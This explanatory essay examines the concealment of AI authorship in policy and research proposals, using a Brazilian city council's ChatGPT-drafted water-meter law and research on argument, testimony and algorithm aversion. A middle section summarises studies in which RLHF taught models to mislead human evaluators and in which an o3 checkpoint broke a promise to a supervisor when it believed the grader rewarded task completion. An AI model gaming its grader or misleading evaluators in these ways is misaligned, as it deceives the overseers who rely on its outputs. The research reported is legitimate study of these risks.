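# Hiding AI authorship of policy and research proposals from decision makers

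## What hiding AI authorship means, and who it is hidden from

Legislators, research funders, ministers and company boards judge proposals that other people bring them, such as bills, grant applications, policy papers and consultants' reports. An AI can now write any of these, and some of the people who submit them don't mention that one did. Those who defend not mentioning it argue that a good idea from an AI won't get a fair hearing if readers know where it came from. Critics reply that readers need to know, because a proposal's origin affects how far they should trust it. AI authorship here means that an AI produced the substance of a proposal (its ideas, argument or evidence), rather than only tidying its spelling or style.

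The AI systems in question are large language models. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and the models write by making that prediction repeatedly. They can draft a whole bill in seconds, and their false statements are as fluent as their true ones.

### The Porto Alegre ordinance

In 2023, councillors in Porto Alegre, a city of 1.3 million people in southern Brazil, passed a law without knowing that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had drafted it. Before the law, the municipal water and sewage department, DMAE, charged residents for a new water meter when thieves took theirs. Residents complained about this for months to Ramiro Rosário, one of the city's 36 councillors. In June, Rosário asked ChatGPT for a municipal bill, originating with the council and not with the mayor, to forbid the charge.

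The city council, Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, later published the exact prompt. It is 49 words long, as Jeantet and Savarese (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*. Other outlets counted characters instead. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* gives 289, and The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT*, a repost of a Washington Post story, gives 250. The Portuguese text has 287 characters with spaces and 239 without, so the outlets probably counted differently.

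ChatGPT, then running the GPT-3.5 model, returned eight articles and a statement of reasons. Two of the provisions had never occurred to Rosário: DMAE would have to replace a stolen meter within 30 days, and if it missed the deadline, the owner would owe nothing for water until the new meter arrived. Another article let DMAE charge anyway if the owner's negligence had made the theft possible.

Rosário filed the text on 7 June without changing a word. He hadn't noticed that the statement of reasons broke off in mid-sentence, where the model had hit its length limit. The council's drafting office noticed, and on 21 June Rosário's staff sent a complete version, also from ChatGPT. Two days later the drafting office put the bill into proper legislative form. It merged the eight articles into two, dropped one that let DMAE issue supplementary rules, and replaced "property owner" with "user of the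 service". The councillors therefore voted on the drafting office's wording of ChatGPT's content. A Wall Street Journal report (republished as To Vima's *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers*) is not quite right that they voted on the bill exactly as ChatGPT had written it. The statement of reasons went through almost verbatim. It appears above Rosário's name in *Projeto de Lei Complementar* (Rosário, 2023) and keeps a grammatical slip from the AI draft ("Com a este Projeto de Lei", roughly "With the this bill").

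The council's lawyer cleared the bill in July. The Constitution and Justice Committee cleared it in August by seven votes to none, including Rosário's, according to the certificate attached to Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer CCJ* (2023). The full council then approved the bill unanimously. Most accounts date that vote to October, though an early version of the report by Jeantet and Savarese put it in the week before Rosário's announcement at the end of November. October must be right, since councillors signed the final wording, Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Redação Final* (2023), between 20 and 26 October. The mayor signed the law, Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023), on 23 November. Six days later Rosário announced on X that the city had the first Brazilian law "made exclusively by artificial intelligence", as quoted in Silicon UK's *Brazilian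 City Passes Law Drafted By ChatGPT*.

Rosário kept quiet on purpose. He told Jeantet and Savarese that if he had spoken earlier, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote", and that it would be unfair to the population to risk losing it "simply because it was written by artificial intelligence". He may have been right about the vote, but nobody can check. He also kept the secret because he wanted to start a debate about AI and show that the city could do the same work with fewer staff. According to To Vima, he had deliberately picked a dull bill that he expected to pass easily. The unanimous vote is weak evidence about the quality of ChatGPT's drafting, because a bill sparing residents the cost of a stolen meter would probably have passed whoever wrote it.

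Some of Rosário's colleagues were fascinated, but others felt duped and accused him of lying to them. João Bosco Vaz, a councillor for the Democratic Labour Party, said that Rosário should have talked to the other councillors first, and called for the law's repeal. Hamilton Sossmeier, the council president, accepted that no rule forbade the method but called it a "dangerous precedent", because more complex laws with other kinds of impact might follow. By the next day he had read more and changed his mind, concluding that "this is going to be a trend". That doesn't resolve his original worry, because if more such bills are coming, some will deal with more complex matters than water meters.

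### What the council lost by not knowing

A decision maker may want a proposal to come with a sound argument, true facts, a person who vouches for it, or someone to hold responsible if it goes wrong. People who argue about AI authorship often fail to distinguish these. Hiding AI authorship did not deprive the Porto Alegre council of all four.

The council could judge the argument for the bill just as well without knowing about the AI authorship. The argument was that residents who already pay for their water shouldn't also pay for a theft, and that a deadline with a penalty would make DMAE act quickly. A councillor can weigh that in a few minutes, and its merits don't depend on whether Rosário, an assistant or a language model thought of it.

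The statement of reasons contains no figures, so it doesn't show how many meters thieves take, what a new one costs, or how long DMAE needs to fit it. Its main factual claim, made twice, is that DMAE is responsible for keeping the meters safe. The council's lawyer disagreed. In Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer Prévio nº 713/23* (2023), the lawyer wrote that responsibility normally falls on the user, who has custody of the meter, and cited three court decisions from the state, though a new law could shift the duty to the city. ChatGPT's text therefore presented a rule as already existing when the bill itself would have to create it. The lawyer's correction was on file three months before the vote and was made without knowing who or what had written the bill, which shows that ordinary review can catch an AI's mistakes even when its authorship is hidden.

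But both the lawyer and the Constitution and Justice Committee considered only legal questions. The other committees and the full council were responsible for judging whether 30 days was workable and what the waived bills would cost. Knowing about ChatGPT would have given them a reason to ask those questions, though it wouldn't have answered them.

The council did lose a sponsor who could vouch for the bill. Councillors can't research every bill, so they rely on the sponsor to have done it. Rosário's six-person team would normally have spent several days on a bill like this one, with an assistant working out how DMAE operates and someone checking the constitution. This time Rosário asked DMAE for help, got no reply, and went ahead with a draft the chatbot wrote in about 15 seconds. He later told the Wall Street Journal's reporters, of the 30-day deadline, "Who knows where she got the 30-day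 thing from!" He told the Washington Post that the AI had searched its database for the best examples of bill drafting in Brazil and abroad. That account of where the clauses came from was also wrong, because GPT-3.5 predicted words from patterns in its training text and did no such search.

The politician did read the proposals and adopt them. He told Brazilian journalists that he thought the waiver was a good idea and kept it, though it wasn't his. This was a real endorsement of the bill's aim, which may be what matters most to a politician's colleagues. But his colleagues also had reason to think that by signing the bill he was vouching for the groundwork.

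It was still almost entirely clear who was responsible for the bill. Rosário's name was on it, 36 councillors voted for it and a mayor signed it, and when colleagues got angry they knew exactly whom to be angry with. The common complaint that nobody is accountable for an AI's work therefore doesn't fit this case. Rosário could take the blame for the 30-day rule, but he couldn't explain it.

### Degrees of AI involvement

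"Written by AI" covers very different amounts of help, and a reader who hears only that phrase learns little. It is worth separating at least these:

- Editing. A person has written the text, and the AI corrects or smooths it. This falls outside AI authorship.
- Drafting. A person decides what to say and the AI finds the words. In a report this is mostly a matter of style. In a statute it can be substance: the switch from "property owner" to "user of the service" presumably brought tenants under the law.
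- Supplying the argument. A person already has a conclusion and the AI produces reasons or evidence for it, as ChatGPT did in the statement of reasons.
- Originating the idea. The measure itself comes from the AI, like the 30-day deadline and the waiver.

By this scale, Rosário's word "exclusively" was too strong. He supplied the central idea, which came from his constituents. He also used legal knowledge in the prompt, instructing that the bill originate with the council. Some bills in Porto Alegre can come only from the mayor, and both the lawyer and the committee later checked whether this was one of them.

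When AI supplies the argument for a proposal, it can leave out the proposer's actual reasons. Rosário's evidence was months of complaints from residents, but the statement of reasons ChatGPT wrote doesn't mention them because they weren't in the prompt. His colleagues read a generic case for the bill instead of the specific one that had persuaded him to sponsor it.

The share of the text that an AI wrote also doesn't determine how much it contributed to a proposal. Global Voices quotes Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator who openly used ChatGPT on a bill to regulate AI, as saying that it supplied "70 percent of what we needed". The other 30 percent of a bill could be minor details or the whole policy. If someone took a proposal's central idea from an AI and wrote every sentence by hand, none of the text would be machine-written, but the most important contribution would still be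 the AI's.

### Non-disclosure, concealment and blind review

Non-disclosure is leaving AI authorship unmentioned, whether or not anyone asked. A councillor who treats a chatbot like a template and never thinks to mention it has only failed to disclose. Concealment is either non-disclosure meant to keep the decision maker from knowing, or a false statement about who wrote the work. Rosário's silence was concealment by his own account, and it let his colleagues go on assuming that a person had written the bill. The Associated Press and Wall Street Journal reports don't describe anyone asking him who wrote it, so the charge of lying, taken literally, is doubtful.

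Decision makers lack much the same information whether an author hid the use of AI deliberately or just didn't mention it. Intent matters more for how harshly to judge the author, and it is usually hard to establish. It is clear in the Porto Alegre case only because Rosário boasted about what he had done. Undeclared AI text has since turned up in the British and Swedish parliaments, and in reports that consultancies sold to governments. In those cases, outsiders mostly have to guess the motive.

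Rosário's defence resembles the case for blind review, in which reviewers judge a paper or grant application without seeing the author's name so that reputation and prejudice can't sway them. He too wanted the idea to be judged on its content. But reviewers in a blind procedure know that the name has been withheld, they have accepted the arrangement, and it applies to every submission. Usually an editor or programme officer also holds the names and can look for conflicts of interest or follow up misconduct. In Porto Alegre, the bill carried Rosário's name, so his colleagues made the usual assumptions about who had done the work and had no idea that anything was being withheld.

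He also chose to reveal it only when the councillors could no longer act on the information except by repealing a law. Finegold, by contrast, thinks AI drafting of laws is inevitable and is happy for legislators to do it, provided everyone knows.

### Ghostwriters and lobbyists

One objection is that politicians rarely write their own material. Speechwriters write speeches, staff write bills, and lobby groups hand legislators finished drafts. If Rosário's team had written the meter bill, nobody would have expected him to say so. He told the newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* that councillors commonly copy the wording of a similar law from another city, and that ChatGPT "does the same thing in its own way".

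The comparison answers the complaint that Rosário put his name to words he hadn't written, but it is a weaker answer to the loss of groundwork. Everyone on the council knows that assistants draft bills, and an assistant who has spent three days on one can explain why the deadline is 30 days and not 60. If a rule is copied from another city, a sceptical councillor can ring that city and ask whether it works, but there was no one to ring about the clause ChatGPT wrote.

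Bills drafted by lobbyists complicate the case against hiding AI authorship, because hiding a lobbyist's role is often worse. A lobbyist has a stake in the outcome, and a legislator who learns of the lobbyist's role knows which way the draft probably leans and which clauses to check closely. ChatGPT had no financial stake in water meters, so in that respect the Porto Alegre council was better off with a secret ChatGPT draft than it would have been with a secret draft from a meter manufacturer. A legislature that accepts unattributed drafts from lobbyists has little standing to object to an unattributed AI draft, but that is a reason to ask where both came from. A lobbyist, once identified, at least knows the business and can answer questions about it.

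## Whether an argument should be judged apart from who or what made it

Rosário's defence of his silence relies on an old and respectable idea, that a proposal's merit doesn't depend on where it came from. The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a claim's origin as if it settled whether the claim is true. A councillor who rejected the 30-day deadline because a chatbot had suggested it would commit this fallacy, since the source has no bearing on whether 30 days is long enough for DMAE to fit a meter. So would a councillor who accepted it because computers are supposed to be objective.

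Who or what made an argument can be evidence of whether it is right, even if it doesn't settle the question. Most people would rightly believe a geologist over a passer-by about the age of a rock. But the geologist's word matters most to someone who hasn't seen the reasons behind it, and a decision maker usually has a written argument to read. So the case for ignoring AI authorship depends on how much a reader who has read the argument can still learn from knowing that an AI wrote it.

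### Screening off

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used probability theory to answer this question. Suppose a listener judges a famous geologist's surprising statement about rocks 90% likely to be true, and an equally surprising one from a 14-year-old with a long arrest record 10% likely. Both speakers then present full technical cases with references. If the cases are equally good, the listener understands them, and the references check out, Yudkowsky argued, the geologist's advantage should be minor at best.

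A simpler example shows why. A sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night adds nothing, because in this example night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. Knowing about the sprinkler "screens off" the night. In the same way, the truth of a claim produces arguments for it, and experts come to believe the claim because of those arguments. A reader who has the whole argument already has what the expert was responding to:

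P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

This holds only if the reader can follow every step and the argument includes everything that bears on the conclusion. If every proposal met both conditions, nobody would need to know whether an AI had written it, but Yudkowsky admitted that neither is ever fully met. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument omits, and judging a step may take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. The economist Robin Hanson added in a comment that people are rarely given a full technical case that they can follow, and that a published argument is often a small part of what convinced its author. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people still defer to authority too much when they could at least partly judge the argument.

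Seventeen years after the post, a commenter worried about the opposite error. The commenter argued that popular cranks win debates because their audiences wrongly think they can follow the technical arguments, and that a partial check can easily miss the single flaw that ruins a case. So a reader's feeling of having checked an argument isn't good evidence that they would have caught a mistake.

### How strict the check has to be

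Readers who check arguments still let some bad ones through, so an argument's origin matters, and we can calculate how much. Suppose a source produces 1,000 arguments, half of them sound, and a reader checks them all, passing 95% of the sound ones and mistakenly passing 20% of the unsound ones. The reader passes 475 sound arguments and 100 unsound ones, so the probability that an argument that passed is sound is 475/575, or about 83%.

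In general, let s be the share of the source's arguments that are sound, a the chance that a sound one passes, and b the chance that an unsound one passes. Out of all the source's arguments, a fraction s·a are sound and pass, and a fraction (1 − s)·b are unsound and pass. Therefore:

P(sound | passes) = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

The origin enters through s. With a fixed at 0.95, these illustrative figures compare a better and a worse source under a loose and a strict check:

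| Share of the source's arguments that are sound | Loose check (b = 0.2) | Strict check (b = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 83% | 99.9% |
| s = 0.2 | 54% | 99.6% |

Under the loose check, the reader should be fairly confident in an argument that passes if it came from the better source, but close to undecided if it came from the worse one. Under the strict check, this difference almost disappears. About 0.4% of the worse source's accepted arguments are unsound, compared with 0.1% of the better source's, and that gap would change hardly any decision about a water meter.

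On some kinds of problem, a strong model is right more often than the average petitioner, so AI authorship should raise a reader's confidence in those cases. AI authorship is also a crude guide to s, because it covers both a 15-second draft from GPT-3.5 and the work of a 2026 model that spent hours testing its own answer.

The source can also affect b, the share of bad arguments that pass. Suppose an AI and a human expert are each right half the time, but the AI's bad arguments are so well written that 40% of them pass, compared with 20% of the expert's. An argument that passes is then 83% likely to be sound if it came from the expert, but only 70% likely if it came from the AI. So someone who thinks AI is as reliable as people can still have a reason to ask who or what made an argument.

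### From proofs to forecasts

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous conjecture in algebra, was false. It concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomial formulas to send each point in a space to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks the space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first.

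The announcement of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture had little authority behind it. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes it as "very casual", and Alpöge credited much of the work to Claude Fable, a model that Alpöge's employer sells. The source didn't matter, because the counterexample is short enough for anyone to check. Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives its three formulas, which send the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can work with fractions can confirm this. The map therefore has no inverse, since an inverse would have to send one point back to three places. The other step is to show that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes more algebra but no judgement.

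The mathematician Terence Tao said the verification was extremely quick. He thought anyone was unlikely to find such a map by brute force, because well over a thousand coefficients have to cancel. However hard the solution was to find, a reader only needs to check it. Tao still disclosed at the end of his post that he had used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations.

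Machine-checked proofs are similar. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement, confirmed the result with Isabelle, a proof assistant. Proof assistants are programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so b is close to zero whoever or whatever wrote the proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author says it means.

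Policy forecasts are at the other extreme. Suppose a proposal predicts that a congestion charge will cut traffic by 15% in five years without hurting shops. A councillor can check the arithmetic and look up the cities it cites. But nobody can check the prediction before the vote, and it is hard to see which cities the author left out or which assumption, changed slightly, would reverse the result. Yudkowsky made an exception for a similar case, global warming, where he wrote that so many observations are relevant that people who try to check the evidence themselves will do even worse than people who try to work out which authority to trust. With a forecast, b is large but of unknown size, so the reader has to rely on the source's record.

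Most proposals mix these kinds of claim. A reader can confirm in minutes that a court decision exists and perhaps rerun a costing in an afternoon, but can't confirm a forecast at all. So a proposal's origin may matter a lot for one paragraph and hardly at all for the next. In Porto Alegre, the council's lawyer could use case law to check the claim about who was responsible for the meters, but nobody could check the 30-day deadline without asking DMAE.

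Reading most policy documents doesn't reliably expose their faults, so a reader can have reason to mark one down for its AI origin even after reading it. Similarly, a scientist who has faked data before deserves extra doubt even after a careful reading of the next paper, because careful reading doesn't usually expose faked data. Some people accept that a busy reader may use signs of AI to decide what to read, but call it prejudice to mark a text down for its origin after reading it. They are right about texts whose faults a reading would reliably expose.

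### Arguments chosen because they persuade

An argument is weaker evidence if someone picked it from a large number because it was convincing. Suppose a proposer has an AI write ten different arguments for a measure and submits whichever one test readers like best. If the measure is bad and each argument has a 20% chance of getting past the decision maker, the chance that at least one of the ten would is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A good measure is almost certain to get through. If half of all such measures are good, then passing the check should raise the decision maker's confidence only from 50% to about 53%. A decision maker who doesn't know about the other nine drafts will think the figure is 83%. (Ten arguments from one model would resemble each other, so the real effect would be smaller.)

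People were choosing the most persuasive of many arguments long before AI. Lobby groups test their messages on focus groups and don't have to disclose how many they discarded. AI has mainly made this easier, and it has done so for both sides, since a legislator's office can get the ten best objections to a measure as easily as the ten best arguments for it. Selection also does little harm when the check is strict. If each argument for a bad measure has a 0.1% chance of passing, ten attempts give the measure only about a 1% chance of getting through. Trying many candidates and keeping whichever one passes a strict test is, for example, a good way to find a counterexample.

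But selection can also happen during an AI's training, before any proposer asks for a draft. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. If the raters can't always tell a right answer from a convincing one, training will favour both. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment in which RLHF raised people's approval of a model's answers by 6% to 14.3%, depending on the task, but barely made the answers more correct. On programming tasks, the share of evaluations that people got wrong rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and across the tasks they passed wrong answers substantially more often. In the terms used above, training had raised b. The models in the experiment are old now, but RLHF still creates the same incentive.

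Political argument shows a similar trade-off. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing the prompt increased it by up to 27%. These methods worked by packing in information, but they also made the models' factual claims less accurate. That should worry anyone who reads policy papers, since conscientious readers tend to trust a text dense with facts. A model asked for a balanced briefing may not be as inaccurate, because these methods aimed at persuasion.

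More recently, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, asked whether models learn to do what their developers want or what is rewarded by the automated grader that scores their outputs in much current training. The two are hard to tell apart because they usually coincide. The researchers took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained each copy further on invented documents. One version of the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave the model a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

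A copy of the model from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early copy broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late copy's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would score well. Højmark and colleagues expect that, with a flawed grader, such a model will pursue what looks correct over what is correct.

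A hurried committee is also a flawed grader. The result is a reason to suspect that b is higher for AI text than it looks, but it gives no estimate of how much higher. It also doesn't establish that released models behave this way when they write policy papers, because the copies lacked the safety training that released models get, and their tasks involved code and promises.

A decision maker told only that an AI wrote a proposal wouldn't know how many drafts the proposer discarded, or whether the AI was asked to find out if the measure would work or to make the best case for it. Those details would be more useful than the label, and just as useful if a human consultant had written the proposal.

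### Testimony

Decision makers accept much of what they read without checking it. A claim is testimony when the listener accepts it partly because a particular speaker vouches for it. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a post on the reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, TsviBT (2025) argued that text from a large language model (LLM) can't be testimony in this sense.

TsviBT argues that "text does not screen off thought", so readers have reason to care how a text was written even when two people publish identical ones. Most statements are hard for listeners to verify, so they rely on the speaker having reasons, answering questions about them, and losing some reputation if the claim turns out wrong. Over time, people learn whom to trust on particular subjects, such as mathematics or money. When someone publishes AI text as their own, readers credit that person with reasons the person may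 not have. TsviBT adds that even if language models turn out to have minds, the text still isn't the testimony of the person who posts it.

LessWrong's moderators drew on this essay for the new rule they announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026). Under their earlier rule, from March 2025, authors who used AI for writing were supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, leave out anything they hadn't verified, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators came to think that this rule was a ban in practice and that they enforced it inconsistently.

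Under the 2026 rule, authors must put "LLM output" in a labelled block that shows which model produced it. That covers text an AI wrote, even if a person then edited it, and text a person wrote that an AI then substantially revised. Light editing and computer code are exempt. Software scans the rest of each post and rejects the post if too much looks machine-written. The moderators objected that the named author hadn't produced the words, an objection that doesn't depend on TsviBT's claim that there is no mind behind AI text. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of some point, the author may have to admit that they didn't write the sentence and aren't that confident. Rosário was in much the same position over the 30 days.

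The rule also exempts facts, arguments and examples that an author found or developed with an AI's help, as long as a person writes the sentences. This makes sense if the aim is to make authors say only what they mean. But it leaves out much of what a decision maker would want to know, because someone could take an entire policy from an AI, write it up by hand and declare nothing. One commenter cared far more about knowing AI's part in the research than about knowing who had chosen the words.

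A case in the comments supports this. The moderators had prominently featured a post about solar storms whose author had used AI in the research. An expert later judged its plasma physics "mostly wrong", but the errors had got past an audience that prides itself on careful reading. A moderator who had defended the post conceded that it probably contained more errors than he would have wanted, though he still thought its main thesis was fine and that most of the complaints about AI research missed the point.

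A good reply to the testimony argument is that politicians already vouch for bills their assistants drafted, and this works if they have read the draft and can call on someone who knows the subject. TsviBT allows that the argument weakens the more an author changes the AI's text. The argument therefore supports requiring the person who signs a proposal to have checked it and be able to answer for it, which is fair whether an AI or an assistant drafted it. Where the reader can check everything, as with the Jacobian counterexample, nobody needs to vouch for it.

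### The case against LessWrong's rule

Some of the rule's critics write posts that LessWrong readers value. Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of language models, often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose in his own style, and edits the result. He read the rule as requiring an AI label on several of his popular posts, and said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere rather than label them. A rule meant to protect readers would then have deprived them of honest labels or good posts. Other readers gave Nanda reason to worry about the labels. One said they mostly skip the AI sections of posts.

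The wider complaint is that rules about origin protect people who already have status. Clear, confident prose used to take education, free time, fluency in the right language, or money to pay someone who had them. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, points out that the rich and powerful have long had this kind of help, and welcomes AI that makes it easier for citizens to tell legislators about their own lives. A rule that labels AI text would mark a submission that a nurse dictated to a chatbot after a night shift, but not one written by a trade association's paid staff. If readers skip labeled submissions, they miss what the nurse knows about the ward. The essay also opposes lobbyists who use AI to pose as many separate citizens, so it doesn't treat origin as irrelevant. It objects to the abuse of power, which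 AI text can help or counter.

The moderators' response to Nanda partly supports this complaint. They told him his posts were fine because the AI had mostly cleaned up his own dictation and their detector had scored all four at zero. They also offered to consider exemptions for authors who messaged them before publishing. But Nanda learned this in a comment thread with the moderators, after reading the rule as covering his work. A newcomer with the same habits might not think to ask, and according to the announcement, a newcomer's first post is unlikely to be approved if it is mostly labelled AI text.

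Nanda suggested that authors could declare that they stand by a text as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator replied that this was roughly the right standard, but that people, including many with good reputations on the site, are bad at judging whether they meet it. Nanda partly agreed, saying that he had never noticed heavily AI-written work done well, which he found odd because he thought it shouldn't be hard. One author who had joined in the objection was two-thirds of the way through a series of dictated posts and sincerely stood by the text, but later decided that the cleaned-up transcripts were nearly useless and rewrote everything by hand. The author mostly blamed the dictation.

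Another critic thought humans are terrible at testimony too, and proposed giving AI models their own accounts so they could publish under their own names and gain or lose reputation. This would let readers learn how reliable a given model is, which is the s in the formula, but it wouldn't give them anyone to hold responsible for a bad bill.

The critics are right that the rule sorts posts by how people made them and will exclude some good ones. LessWrong accepts this because it gets far more submissions than its moderators can read closely. A legislature votes on fewer proposals and can question the sponsor of each, so it has less excuse for rejecting proposals unread because AI wrote them, and more reason to ask who checked the groundwork.

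### Fluency without effort

Readers have always judged arguments partly by how well they are written. This is reasonable, because someone who explains a complicated subject clearly has usually thought about it. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that language models have broken this connection between clear writing and thought. He builds on psychologists' idea of epistemic vigilance, the largely automatic way people check what others tell them for reasons to doubt it. People look for hesitation, incompetence or a hidden motive, and if they notice nothing wrong, they provisionally accept the message.

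Maynard calls an AI's fluency, helpfulness and apparent lack of self-interest "honest non-signals", because the AI really has these qualities but they don't indicate what they would in a person. People have learned to ignore other signals that are easy to produce, such as an advertiser's claim to be the best, but in that case they can see that the claim took no effort and that the advertiser wants their money. AI text looks as though it took effort, and readers can't see a motive behind it.

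*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) describes the difference in terms of what a speaker risks. Confident people risk their reputations and suffer over time for being wrong, which keeps their confidence roughly in line with their knowledge. An AI's confidence isn't constrained in this way. This is a useful account of why b might be higher for AI text, but some AI proposals have a named sponsor, who has a reputation to lose and so a reason to check what the AI wrote. That reason wasn't strong enough for Rosário.

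Maynard presents the idea as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. He says the effect should be weaker when readers have been warned, know the subject well, are comparing several sources, or know that they are making an important decision. A good parliamentary committee would meet most of these conditions. Vigilance is also partly learned. People became more sceptical of advertising during the twentieth century, and they may learn to discount smooth prose too.

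However, Maynard is mostly concerned with people who know that they are talking to an AI. Someone who reads a bill with a councillor's name on it doesn't know that an AI wrote it, so they have no cue to discount the prose and get no practice in doing so. If the hypothesis is right, concealment should make the problem worse.

Fluency was always an unfair test of a proposal, since it favoured polished nonsense over good ideas in clumsy English. Some people will be glad that readers who can no longer rely on it will have to look at the evidence. That takes time, though, and bad writing used to save readers some of it by exposing many bad proposals early. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, would shift this work to authors. Branwen doesn't object to AI help as such, but thinks that anyone who posts AI text as their own contribution must first check that its references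 exist and support it, and must fix its mistakes. In Branwen's view, writing something should never take much less effort than reading it. A decision maker could enforce this without detecting AI, by asking a proposal's sponsor to explain any figure in it on the spot.

### Whether origin is relevant, and whether readers use it well

People who argue about hiding AI authorship often confuse whether a proposal's origin is relevant evidence with whether readers who learn the origin will use it well. Origin is relevant whenever readers don't check a proposal thoroughly and AI arguments differ from human ones in how often they are sound or how easily bad ones go unnoticed. This is usually the case for policy proposals. But knowing the origin can still make a decision worse if readers give it too much or too little weight.

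The figures for the loose check illustrate both dangers. Suppose half of an AI's arguments are sound, the same as for people, but a councillor believes only one in five is. If the councillor learns that an AI wrote a proposal, he or she will give its argument a 54% chance of being sound when it deserves 83%, and may vote down a good measure. Now suppose only one in five of the AI's arguments is sound, and the proposer hides the AI's role. The councillor will assume a person wrote the proposal and give its argument 83% when it deserves 54%.

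Rosário expected his colleagues to make the first mistake. Even if he was right, the bill's origin was still relevant, and by hiding it he exposed them to the second mistake. He was also poorly placed to make that choice for them, because he wanted the bill to pass. His critics can't show that disclosure would have improved the vote just by showing that the information mattered. The effect of disclosure depends on how people react to learning that an AI wrote something, which researchers can measure by giving them the same text with and without an AI label.

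## How an AI label changes readers' judgement

An AI label is a statement to readers that an AI wrote or helped write a text. Rosário was sure such a label would have kept his bill from a vote. Researchers tested similar predictions years before chatbots could draft laws, and the two best-known papers from that period seem to contradict each other.

### Aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's when the algorithm does as well or better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of it, with small sums of money at stake. In the first, 361 participants played an admissions officer and used details from real business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made its own predictions from the same details. Before the paid round, some participants watched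 the model make 15 forecasts and saw how far off each one was. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, others did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

People were less willing to bet on the model after seeing it make forecasts, even though it was more accurate than the human forecasters in every study. In one task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers, the human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Participants who saw both the model's forecasts and a person's were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83% of them saw it do better. Seeing a person make bigger mistakes didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on that person.

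Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The researchers asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them the figure of 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. (He weighed 164.) Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the figure, and the rest that it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm did nothing but average those guesses. The measure was how far people moved towards the advice:

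weight on advice = (revised guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

If someone first guesses 143 pounds and moves to 153 after seeing advice of 163, the weight given to the advice is 50%. On average, people moved 45% of the way towards the algorithm's figure and 30% of the way towards the same figure from other people. Logg and colleagues got similar results when participants predicted how songs would place in the charts and how attractive one stranger would find another. They also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. Like Rosário, the academics expected aversion to the algorithm, which was the opposite of the result.

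The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.70. Among those who had seen the model's forecasts, confidence in it was only 2.49. People were fairly favourable to the algorithm until they saw it make mistakes, and participants in the 2019 experiments never saw it make any. A councillor who has never caught a chatbot in an error may therefore treat an AI label quite differently from one who has recently searched for a court case that a chatbot invented. By now, many councillors must have had that kind of experience. But the chatbot that invented the case may not be the one that wrote the bill, whereas participants in the 2015 studies had watched the same model they were betting on.

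### What the meta-analyses add

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to try to explain when people are averse to AI and when they appreciate it. To compare studies that used different scales, they expressed each result as Cohen's d, the difference between the average responses to the AI and to the human, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual responses vary). Positive values favour the AI.

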